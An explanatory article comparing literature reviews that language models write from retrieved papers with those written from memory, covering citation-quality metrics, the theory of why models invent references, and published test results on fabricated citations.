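# Automated Literature Reviews Written from Retrieved Sources and from Model Memory

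## The two ways of writing a review and the measures used to compare them

A literature review summarises and compares the published research on a topic and cites the works it covers. Computer scientists usually call it a survey. Researchers write reviews to open a thesis or an article, and journals also publish them as standalone articles so that a newcomer can learn the state of a field without reading hundreds of papers. Large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of text to continue a piece of writing, now produce such reviews on request.

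A model can write a literature review in two ways. In parametric generation, also called writing from memory, it draws on what training has stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In evidence-grounded generation, a system searches a collection of papers, places the passages it finds in the model's input, and has the model tie each claim to one of those passages. The resulting reviews may look identical, with equally even prose and the same bracketed citations. Judging how far to trust those citations involves several questions, and researchers have a separate measure for most of them.

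### What a review has to do

According to *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Literature Review*, a good review does more than collect papers. It discusses them critically, identifies problems of method and points out gaps in the research. Readers should come away with a rough idea of the field's achievements, debates and open questions. *Systematic vs. Narrative Reviews in Sport and Exercise Psychology* presents similar criteria as questions for judging a finished review, such as whether the writer found the most relevant research, how consistent the evidence is and what explains the variation.

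A database search can show in seconds whether a cited paper exists, but judging whether a criticism of its method is fair requires an expert in the field, which is expensive. Many measurements of automatic reviews therefore deal with the references and the claims attached to them. A system could score near 100% on all of these tests and still produce reviews that list papers without analyzing them.

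### Writing from memory

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Software picks one of the probable tokens, appends it and runs the model again. If someone asks for a review of research on street trees and summer heat, the opening sentences follow the patterns of the many texts on cities and climate in the training data. After "street trees lower the air temperature beneath them", an opening bracket is likely because academic prose often has one there. A surname is likely to follow, most likely one that appeared near similar sentences in the training data, and then a year. The same procedure produces the reference list, where an entry has a title made of words typical of such titles, then a journal that publishes such work, a volume and page numbers.

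The model does not look anything up during this loop. If a reference appeared many times in the training data, the most likely continuation may be the real reference, correct to the page number. Otherwise, the model still generates a complete entry, formatted correctly but citing a paper that does not exist.

A human reviewer ideally takes a claim from the paper, whereas a model writing from memory generates the claim first and then predicts the kind of reference that usually follows such a claim. The cited paper may therefore exist but have no connection to the sentence that cites it.

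Evaluators isolate writing from memory with a closed-book test, in which the model has neither a search tool nor supplied documents. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) object that closed-book question answering, as normally run, doesn't require sources and so tests only part of what a user needs. Tests built for literature reviews do require sources. For example, in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2024) gave models the title, keywords and abstract of a published review and asked for about 1,000 words with ten references.

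### Writing from retrieved sources

The usual technique for grounding is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced it by coupling a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. A system for literature reviews needs research papers instead of Wikipedia. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) is a representative example.

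Asai and colleagues first built a collection of 234 million passages. They split the main text of 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and put the paper's title at the start of each block. A model called a retriever turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists.

When a user types a question, the retriever converts it into an embedding as well and fetches the passages with the nearest embeddings, 100 of them in OpenScholar. A language model also reduces the question to keywords for Semantic Scholar, a public database of papers whose search function works poorly with long questions. A web search restricted to academic sites adds up to ten more results.

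Many of the retrieved passages are irrelevant, so a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, scores each passage for relevance. OpenScholar keeps only the highest-scoring passages, ten for questions that need several papers, with at most three from any one paper. It also includes citation counts in the score, which presumably favors well-known work over new work.

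The surviving passages go into the model's input together with the question. The model still drafts its text by next-token prediction, but it now continues from text that includes the passages, and it is meant to mark each claim with the number of a passage. Bibliographic details can be copied from the collection's records rather than predicted, and software can easily detect a marker that doesn't match a stored paper, so invented references should be rare with this method. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that standard RAG does not supply references by itself, so the markers have to be added.

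The last step is to check the draft. In OpenScholar, the model writes up to three comments on its own draft (for example, that it covers results from only one kind of task), searches again if a comment requires it, and revises. It then looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and cites one of the retrieved passages for each. A deep research agent, a product that works for minutes on a single request, follows the same sequence but goes through many rounds of searching and reading before it writes.

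A relevant paper can be lost at any of these stages. It may be missing from the collection because of a paywall, the retriever may miss it, the reranker may rank it just below the cutoff, or the model may receive it but not use it. When a grounded review omits an important paper, readers cannot tell from the text which of these happened.

### Why the contrast is a matter of degree

Schreieder and colleagues sorted 134 papers on text generation with evidence, collected in early 2025. Of the 126 approaches that use outside sources, 58% retrieve before writing, as in the sequence above, 20% work from documents that the user supplies, and 4% have the model start searches while it writes. The remaining 18% write first and look for evidence afterwards, so they don't fit neatly into either writing from memory or writing from sources.

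In the write-first method that Bohnet and colleagues describe, the model answers a question without retrieval. The system then combines the question and answer into a search query and, from the passages returned, picks the highest-scoring one that contains the answer. The reader sees a claim with a real source that may well support it, but the model produced the claim without using that source. Bohnet and colleagues also studied models that produce the reference to the source from memory, without any search.

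Answering from memory and attaching citations afterwards makes the citations measurably worse but hardly affects the answers. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested both designs on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, using questions that have several correct answers. The model gave 40.4% of the correct short answers with five retrieved passages in its input, and 38.3% without any. The retrieved passages fully supported 73.6% of the statements written from them, while citations attached afterwards fully supported only 26.7% of the statements written from memory.

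A system can also retrieve first and write from memory anyway. The mathematics of Lewis and colleagues makes clear why. Write x for the request, y for the text, z for a retrieved passage and θ for the weights of the generator. The probability of the text is then

- from memory: pθ(y | x)
- with retrieval: the sum, over the retrieved passages z, of p(z | x) · pθ(y | x, z)

where p(z | x) is the retriever's estimate of how relevant z is. The weights θ appear in both lines. Retrieval adds a condition to the prediction and removes nothing that training put in. If the passage barely alters the probability of a sentence, so that pθ(y | x, z) is close to pθ(y | x), the sentence came from memory, whatever marker stands behind it.

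Lewis and colleagues saw this in their own system. On a standard set of search questions, it answered 11.8% correctly in cases where none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. A system that only copied answers from documents would have scored zero in those cases. The system also wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway using a retrieved document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. That document had a strong influence when the system produced the word "Sun", but no document mattered more than another for the rest of the title. The same generator also completed the title without retrieval when given only "The Sun", which indicates that the rest came from memory.

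Memory is often useful in this role, since a model with no background knowledge could hardly connect two papers that use different words for the same thing. But because the model draws on memory, the label "grounded" describes how a system is built, and how much of a given review rests on its sources has to be measured. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments through June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that retrieval exposes a model to evidence but does not ensure that the selected sources are correct or that the text represents them faithfully.

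### Existence, support, provenance and coverage

*A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists three things that can go wrong when a model surveys a field. The model may cite a study that does not exist, attach a finding to the wrong source, or produce a summary that reflects its training data rather than the retrieved papers. The first is a failure of existence, the second of support, and the third of provenance. A fourth property, coverage, concerns what the review leaves out.

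Existence means that the cited work is real and its bibliographic details are right. In practice someone has to decide how wrong a reference may be before it counts as invented. Tang and colleagues request seven elements for every reference: title, authors, journal, year, volume, first page and last page. Their program looks for the best match in Semantic Scholar and accepts the reference as real in either of two cases:

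- the title matches (at least 80% of it) and so does at least one other element;
- the title does not match, but at least three of the other six elements do.

The second rule counts genuine papers with garbled titles as real, but it would also accept an invented title listed with a real article's authors, journal and year. When Asai and colleagues test models without retrieval, they check only whether the title exists. Rates of invented references from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable.

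Support means that the cited source states or implies the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition, which calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In one of the paper's examples, the source supports the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. It never mentions his age, but it gives the dates of his birth (February 1943) and the album (November 1968), and the definition allows simple reasoning from the source. The sentence "He was 25 years old" cannot be judged until the context shows who he is and what date is meant. Reviews contain many such sentences ("the effect is weaker in children"), so a checker that looks at them one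 at a time has to restore what they refer to.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately assess whether a source supports a statement rather than whether the statement is true, and they treat the source's quality as a separate matter. A sentence that accurately reports its cited paper is fully supported even if the paper is mistaken. If a true sentence cites the wrong paper, it has no support.

Provenance is whether a claim came from the retrieved text or the model's memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from memory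 and then attached a supporting document, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an experiment on the model rather than a comparison of the text with its source.

The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to check a fact about Berlin, but it matters more in a review. A writer who starts from the papers may find something unexpected in them, while one who starts from a belief and looks for a paper that agrees will tend to miss the papers that disagree. Wallat and colleagues raise a related concern about law and medicine, where documents are so complex that someone checking whether they support an answer may get it wrong, and a reader may trust the answer because it appears to come from the document.

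The literature uses the word "faithfulness" for both support and provenance. Wallat and colleagues reserve it for provenance and call support "correctness", but note that earlier work often uses "answer faithfulness" to mean support. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also uses faithfulness to mean support, taking its measures from a benchmark called RAGChecker. There, faithfulness is the proportion of correct facts that the retrieved pages support, and a separate measure, "self-knowledge", covers correct facts that appear in none of them. Self-knowledge gives some information about provenance, because a fact absent from every retrieved page must have come from somewhere else. However, a fact that appears in the pages may still have come from memory. The simplest solution is to keep faithfulness as the umbrella term and to specify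 whether support or provenance is meant.

Coverage is how much of the relevant literature a review includes. Nobody has a complete list of that literature, so evaluators compare the automatic review with one written by an expert. They count either how many of the expert's references it also cites or how many of the expert's main points it also makes.

### The formulas

Support has two standard measures. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them for human judges, building on the test of Rashkin and colleagues:

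- citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements
- citation precision = citations that help to support their statement ÷ all citations

A statement is normally a sentence. Liu and colleagues count every sentence about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader is not obvious to another. Precision is needed alongside recall because a text could achieve high recall simply by citing every page on the internet after each sentence.

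Gao and colleagues automated the human judgment. Their benchmark, ALCE, uses an entailment model, φ, which takes two texts and returns 1 if the first implies the second and 0 if it does not. Such models can be wrong, and how often they are is a separate problem. Let s be a statement and C the set of passages it cites.

- The recall of s is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
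- A citation c in C is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages in C, s) = 1. In words, c cannot support the statement alone, and the rest can do so without it.
- The precision of c is 1 if s has recall 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The benchmark averages recall over statements and precision over citations. Liu and colleagues give credit to a source that supports only part of a statement whenever all the citations together support the statement fully and no single one does. ALCE gives such a source credit only if the remaining citations would not fully support the statement without it. The difference can be large, as the example below shows.

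Coverage has two measures as well:

- reference recall = papers on the expert's reference list that the automatic review also cites ÷ papers on that list
- key-point recall = main points of the expert's review that the automatic review also makes ÷ main points of the expert's review

For key-point recall, Tang and colleagues use a method that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 for long documents. A language model extracts ten key points from the expert's review, another judges whether the generated text covers each of them, and the scores are averaged over all reviews in the test. Tang and colleagues explain that their reference recall differs from their existence score in that they match the generated references against the expert's list instead of a database. Taken literally, this means they divide the number of matches by the number of generated references, whereas recall is usually calculated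 by dividing by the length of the expert's list.

Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 different metrics in the work they examined, but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. One is ALCE, so its versions of citation recall and precision are the closest the field has to standard measures.

### A worked example

Take an invented paragraph about street trees and heat. It has five statements and six citations, to papers A to F.

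1. Street trees lower the air temperature beneath them by day (A). Paper A reports exactly this.
2. The cooling is stronger in dry cities than in humid ones, and it vanishes at night (B, C). Paper B compares the climates and paper C measures the nights.
3. Watering the trees strengthens the cooling (D). Paper D does not exist.
4. Fewer people on tree-lined streets go to hospital during heat waves (E). Paper E is real, but it is about electricity use.
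5. Trees cost less than reflective roofs for each degree of cooling (F). Paper F reports this.

An expert has reviewed the same topic, citing 20 papers and making ten main points. The 20 papers include A, B, E and F, and the ten points cover statements 1 to 4.

Five of the six references (83%) exist. If the invented paper D had the same authors, journal and year as a real article, Tang and colleagues' matching rule would count it as real, and the score would be 100%.

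Statements 1, 2 and 5 are fully supported, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. A and F each support their statement on their own. B and C each support half of statement 2, so both are needed. D and E contribute nothing. Four of the six citations therefore count, which makes citation precision 4/6, or 67%, by either rule.

If the writer adds a seventh citation, to a real paper G that repeats the night-time finding of paper C, that finding gains a second source, which most reviewers would think an improvement. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, B, C and G all count, and precision rises to 5/7, or 71%. Under the ALCE rule, C and G are both irrelevant, because B and either one of them are enough to support the statement. Only A, B and F still count, so precision falls to 3/7, or 43%.

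For the original six citations, reference recall is 4/20, or 20%. A paragraph with six references can score at most 30% against a list of 20. Dividing the same four matches by the number of generated references gives 4/6, or 67%. Paper E counts as one of the four matches even though the paragraph misreports it.

Key-point recall is 4/10, or 40%. Two of the four points come from statements 3 and 4, one of which cites a nonexistent source and the other a source about electricity. Both points still count because the measure compares only key points, not citations.

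Provenance cannot be calculated from the paragraph. Suppose an experimenter removes paper A from the model's input and statement 1 stays the same, while statements 2 and 5 change when their sources are removed. The citation to A is then probably post-rationalised, and three of the six citations (B, C and F) both support their statements and helped to produce them. If the model had written the same paragraph without a search tool, none of the citations would meet the conditions of Wallat and colleagues, but every other score above would be the same.

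The table compares this paragraph with two more extreme ones on the same topic. The copied paragraph consists of five sentences taken from paper A, all about a single finding and each citing A. The misfiled paragraph makes five of the expert's points and cites 12 papers from the expert's list, but it cites every paper for the wrong statement.

| Measure | Original paragraph | Copied paragraph | Misfiled paragraph |
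| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| References that exist | 83% (5/6) | 100% (1/1) | 100% (12/12) |
| Citation recall | 60% (3/5) | 100% (5/5) | 0% (0/5) |
| Citation precision | 67% (4/6) | 100% (5/5) | 0% (0/12) |
| Reference recall | 20% (4/20) | 5% (1/20) | 60% (12/20) |
| Key-point recall | 40% (4/10) | 10% (1/10) | 50% (5/10) |

If a study reported only existence and coverage, the misfiled paragraph would rank first, although a reader who followed any of its citations would find nothing relevant. If it measured only citation quality, the copied paragraph would rank first, although it is hardly a review. Gao and colleagues tested something similar to the copied paragraph on their own benchmark by submitting the top retrieved passage, with a citation to itself, as the whole answer, and then only its first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores. The full passage lost points on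 fluency because it was far longer than a human answer, and the two sentences lost points on correctness because they covered too little of the question.

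## Theory: why references are hard to recall from memory

A model writing from memory can describe a finding correctly and still cite it wrongly, because the two tasks draw on different kinds of knowledge. Thousands of texts explain how trees cool a street, and a model that has learned from them can restate the finding in new words. But although a paper's topic makes some words likely in its title, it does not determine the third author, the volume or the first page, and nobody could work these out without having seen them.

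Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts like 17 < 252,395, which follow from a rule that a model can learn. Errors inside references fit this distinction. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models citing real papers got the title right most often and the DOI, a paper's permanent identification code, least often. Every model has trouble with volume and page numbers. The number of details also matters, because a model that gets each of seven details right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get only about 70% of its references entirely right.

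### The share of facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala ask how often a model must get arbitrary facts wrong even if its training data contain no errors. Their answer starts from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 mentions of papers, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of their paper. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that its paper does not appear among the other 9,999. A mention in a newly written text is in almost the same position as the removed one, so by the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of new mentions should be of papers missing from the training data.

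The 20% is a share of mentions, not of papers. If the other 8,000 mentions cover only 1,000 papers, two thirds of the papers appear just once, but the estimate is still 20%.

### The bound, premise by premise

The result of Kalai and Vempala concerns a model that generates text without a prompt, and it needs five premises:

1. Each training document contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
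2. The training data contain no falsehoods. Real data do, which should only make matters worse.
3. Far more false statements are possible than true ones. This clearly holds for references, since anyone can combine names, title words and page numbers into endless papers that do not exist.
4. After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text.
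5. The model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a text generator, the statements that it produces with a given probability must have that same frequency, on average, in real text.

The model has to produce unseen references about as often as they appear in real text (premise 5), which is 20% of the time in the example. It cannot distinguish real unseen references from false ones (premise 4), and almost all unseen references are false (premise 3), so nearly all of that 20% is invented.

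The exact statement subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, here the number of mentions. Assume perfect calibration and a million possible false references for every real one. The bound for the example is then 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.07, or about 13%. The last correction shrinks as the data grow, as the table shows.

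| Mentions | One-off share | Miscalibration | Minimum error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.20 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 0 | 1% |

The fourth row describes a model that only repeats references from its training data. It never invents references, but it also never produces the 20% of references in real text that are new, so its miscalibration is about 0.20 and the bound falls to about zero.

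Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound on the error rate cannot be raised much in general. They construct a crude model that, in the example, picks a seen statement 80% of the time and a random unseen one otherwise. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most 20%.

Ordinary training tends to produce calibration, even though developers don't aim for it directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the probabilities were too high or too low for the statements to which the model gives high probability, rescaling them would improve its score, so training pushes the model toward that correction.

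*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in simulations that errors rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the errors in some cases but worsened calibration, a tradeoff the formula predicts.

### Whether references really are one-off facts

The example assumed a one-off share of 20%, but Kalai and Vempala doubt that the real share for references is high. Academics publish to attract attention, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Only very recent papers should be exceptions. They conclude that their theorem gives no reason for a model to invent article titles, and they suspect limited capacity instead, since the weights must store references along with everything else. *Evaluating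 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) repeats the point and compares a neural network unfavorably with a plain database of titles.

This argument is based on how academics behave, and neither paper counts references in a training corpus. The share that appear only once may be higher for complete references than for titles, because many pages that mention a paper leave out its volume and page numbers. Still, the bound fits new and obscure papers better than well-known work, where it probably explains little about invented references.

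A second theorem, from Kalai and colleagues in 2025, covers limited capacity as well. It applies to a set with equal numbers of real and randomly invented references, where a reference counts as "judged real" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If 5% of these judgments are wrong, a calibrated model will produce false references at least about 10% of the time. The theorem holds whether the misjudgments come from rare facts or from a network that stores common facts badly.

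Early experiments had already linked models' errors to the rarity of facts in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more of them. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on them. Retrieval reduced the dependence on training data.

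In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of questions but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on another 10%. The top retrieved document contained the right answer for 88% of the questions in the first group and only 14% in the second. These models are long obsolete, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of later work, concludes that failures on rare and time-bound knowledge have persisted while average performance improved.

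### Why a model guesses when it could decline

When a model can't recall a reference, it could decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a page number correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns nothing. A developer who selects models by their scores will therefore favor one that guesses. Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

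Some of the measures used for literature reviews have the same flaw. Citation recall gives a statement zero whether it has no citation or an invented one, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Reference recall ignores invented entries. Citation precision and the share of references that exist do penalize bad guesses.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models from 2025 the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

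| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but if each wrong answer deducts one point, o4-mini scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. For example, the question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure, because a mistake loses three points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it is better to decline and score zero.

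In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the question didn't state a penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the question included the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

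The argument shows that common tests reward guessing, but these experiments do not measure how much of the guessing in a particular product comes from those tests.

### Where the argument stops applying

The bound applies to calibrated models, but the models people use have usually had further training that makes them less calibrated. OpenAI's measurements on a multiple-choice test, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before this training and less so after it. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

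Their 2025 paper also extends the bound to prompts and to training data that contain "I don't know", but the extended version needs much more data. Its main correction is (35 + 6 ln n)/√n. For a million mentions this is 12 percentage points, compared with 0.7 in the original. For 10,000 mentions it is 90 points, which leaves no useful bound in the worked example. The extension also assumes that each prompt has a single correct answer, which fits a question about the first page of a named paper but not a request for a review, where the model chooses the papers. It could avoid most errors by citing only famous work, but the review would then cover less of the literature.

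Premise 4 is the most contested. It assumes both that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that they are equally frequent. If only the first assumption holds, one of the corrections grows with the amount of training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version of the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough, and it is already uninformative in the worked example. The correction would be negligible again if there were a trillion false references for every real one, a ratio that seems plausible for complete references.

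Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the premise because, in science, some unseen statements are more plausible than others. A model that could not tell them apart would almost never state a new truth. They instead assume a limited set of plausible candidates. If half of these are true, a model that draws from the set will produce one discovery for every falsehood. In their experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more one-off facts correctly predicted more results they had not seen.

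This objection is stronger for a review's synthesis than for its references. A model can soundly infer that "the cooling is probably weaker in humid cities" even if no training text says so, but it cannot infer a page number. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, so it cannot be used to predict how well a model will compare studies or criticize their methods.

The theory also does not show that supplying documents would remove the errors. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document in its input, since a checker could compare the output with the document and discard any mistakes. The argument for a minimum error rate therefore does not apply, but the actual rate may still be well above zero. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards guessing. Even with passages supplied, the six small open models tested in *Cited but Unused*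 (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their checkable claims from memory.

### Predictions that experiments can check

If rarity causes the errors, models should make more of them on little-cited papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* summarizes a 2025 study by Niimi, which found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. This gradual rise fits the capacity explanation at least as well as the bound, which depends only on facts seen exactly once. Comparing models of different sizes could help to distinguish the two explanations. The bound holds for any learning method and network size, while errors due to limited capacity should become rarer as models grow.

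Recent papers should also be harder to recall, because few texts had mentioned them when training ended. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) could confirm a much smaller share of references when they restricted models to papers from recent years. For Claude Sonnet, the share fell from 38% to 12%.

A model that may decline to answer should make fewer errors, provided it recognizes what it does not know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in July 2026, gave 57 models 200 invented species names and explicit permission to answer "NA". The share of names treated as real ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. Because every model had that permission, the test cannot show how much it helped, but it clearly was not enough for the weakest models. The direct test for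 references is to make the same request with and without permission to leave a citation blank, and to count the invented references and the real ones that the model omits when it has permission.

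## Tests of references produced from memory alone

In a closed-book test of references, researchers ask a model for references from memory and look each one up. In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from short reviews on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18% (cited in Naser, 2026, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*). Later studies cover many more models and report rates of invented references from about 10% to 98%. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers asked for and what they accepted as real.

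### References inside a written review

Tang and colleagues ran the test closest to writing a review. They took 1,105 articles published in 2023 in the journals of Annual Reviews, which invites experts to review their own fields. They then gave five models from 2024 two tasks. In the first, a model received an article's title and keywords and listed the ten most relevant studies. In the second, it also received the abstract and wrote a 1,000-word review with ten references.

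| Model | References that exist, list only | References that exist, with review | Key-point recall of the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.1% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.3% | 28.9% | 38.8% |

The fifth model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, scored 4.9% and 29.1% when writing reviews. Even for Claude, about four in ten references failed the check.

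Key-point recall probably overstates the performance of all five models. The prompt included the abstract of the expert's review, which normally states several of the review's main points, so a model could get credit for those points by repeating them.

Every model in the table did better when it wrote the references along with a review, and GPT-4o more than doubled its score. Tang and colleagues suggest that the text and the references constrain each other. This is plausible because a sentence about a specific finding limits which papers it could cite. But the list task did not include the abstract, so the models also had less information about the topic, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

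The references that did exist came mostly from 2010 to 2020 and were heavily cited. In the list task, Claude's correct references averaged from 652 citations in physics to 1,984 in mathematics, which also had the highest share of real references (62%). Across the six disciplines, the correlation between average citation count and the share of real references was 0.40 for Claude and 0.51 for DeepSeek, but this is weak evidence with only six data points. Claude's correct references had more citations in chemistry than in biology, but a smaller share of its chemistry references were real (44% against 58%).

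### Requests for recent papers

The theory predicts more errors on recent papers, which Zhao and colleagues tested directly in March 2026. They wrote 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports..." across six groups of disciplines and gave them to four models under five sets of instructions. The models produced 17,443 references. The table shows the share that the checking program could confirm.

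| Instruction | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One paragraph, five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, within a range of years ending in 2025 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| A survey of three or four approaches, eight references | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| One paragraph, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
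| All three constraints, eight references | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Limiting references to a range of years, typically about five, reduced their accuracy the most. At most 2.6% of the references in that condition had a year outside the range. The models still produced complete entries with plausible dates, so someone checking only the format and years would not have noticed the errors.

The percentages in the table are somewhat too low because the program counts some references as neither existing nor fabricated. It scores each reference on how closely it matches the nearest database record, with the title weighted 60%, the authors 20%, the year 15% and the journal or conference 5%. References that score at least 0.85 count as existing, and those that score below 0.60 count as fabricated. The rest are "unresolved", and they made up 36% to 61% of the references in each cell of the table.

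Zhao and colleagues therefore checked 100 references by hand. Of the 35 that the program had left unresolved, 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet's references in the first row, about 43% were real, 37% were invented and 20% remain unclear. The same adjustment raises the best result in the table from 47.5% to only about 52%.

The hand check also showed typical kinds of invented references. Some titles closely paraphrased real ones. Some author lists combined surnames from the right field that had never appeared together on a paper, and some entries attributed a nonexistent title to a real journal.

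In two larger studies, models invented a higher share of their references when the work was recent. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. The share of invented references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training had presumably ended before many of the 2025 papers appeared. Naser asked ten models for "important and influential" papers and, separately, for recent advances from 2020 to 2025. Of the references they gave, 55% were invented for the first request and 74% for the second, and all ten models did worse on recent work.

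How recent a paper a model can recall depends on when its training ended. *Priced Guidance* (2026) tested this by giving Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 machine-learning papers, each a top selection from a daily online list, and asking it to describe each paper's problem, method and findings. The model did well on papers listed up to November 2025, but its scores fell sharply on later ones. The concentration of correct references between 2010 and 2020 is therefore specific to the models of 2024. However, the test measured only recall of a paper's content from its title, and a model that can describe a paper may still get its authors or page numbers wrong.

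### Why the rates differ between studies

Three of the studies tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from August 2025, and got very different results. In one, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it.

| Study | Request | What counted as real | Real references from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
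| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | 10, 20 or 30 references in a field of computer science | Title at least 90% similar to a known one | 86% |
| Naser | At least eight papers on a topic, or a choice from a supplied list | Weighted match of title, authors and year, at least 80 out of 100 | 71% |
| Topaz and colleagues | One missing reference in a biomedical passage | Matching title and a working identifier | 45% |

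The results differ partly because the tests made different requests. A model asked to list papers on a field can choose the ones it remembers best, but a model asked to fill in a missing reference in a passage needs a paper that fits one sentence. In the biomedical test, 50 of the 69 missing references were themselves fabrications that had been published, so there may not be a real paper that fits in every case.

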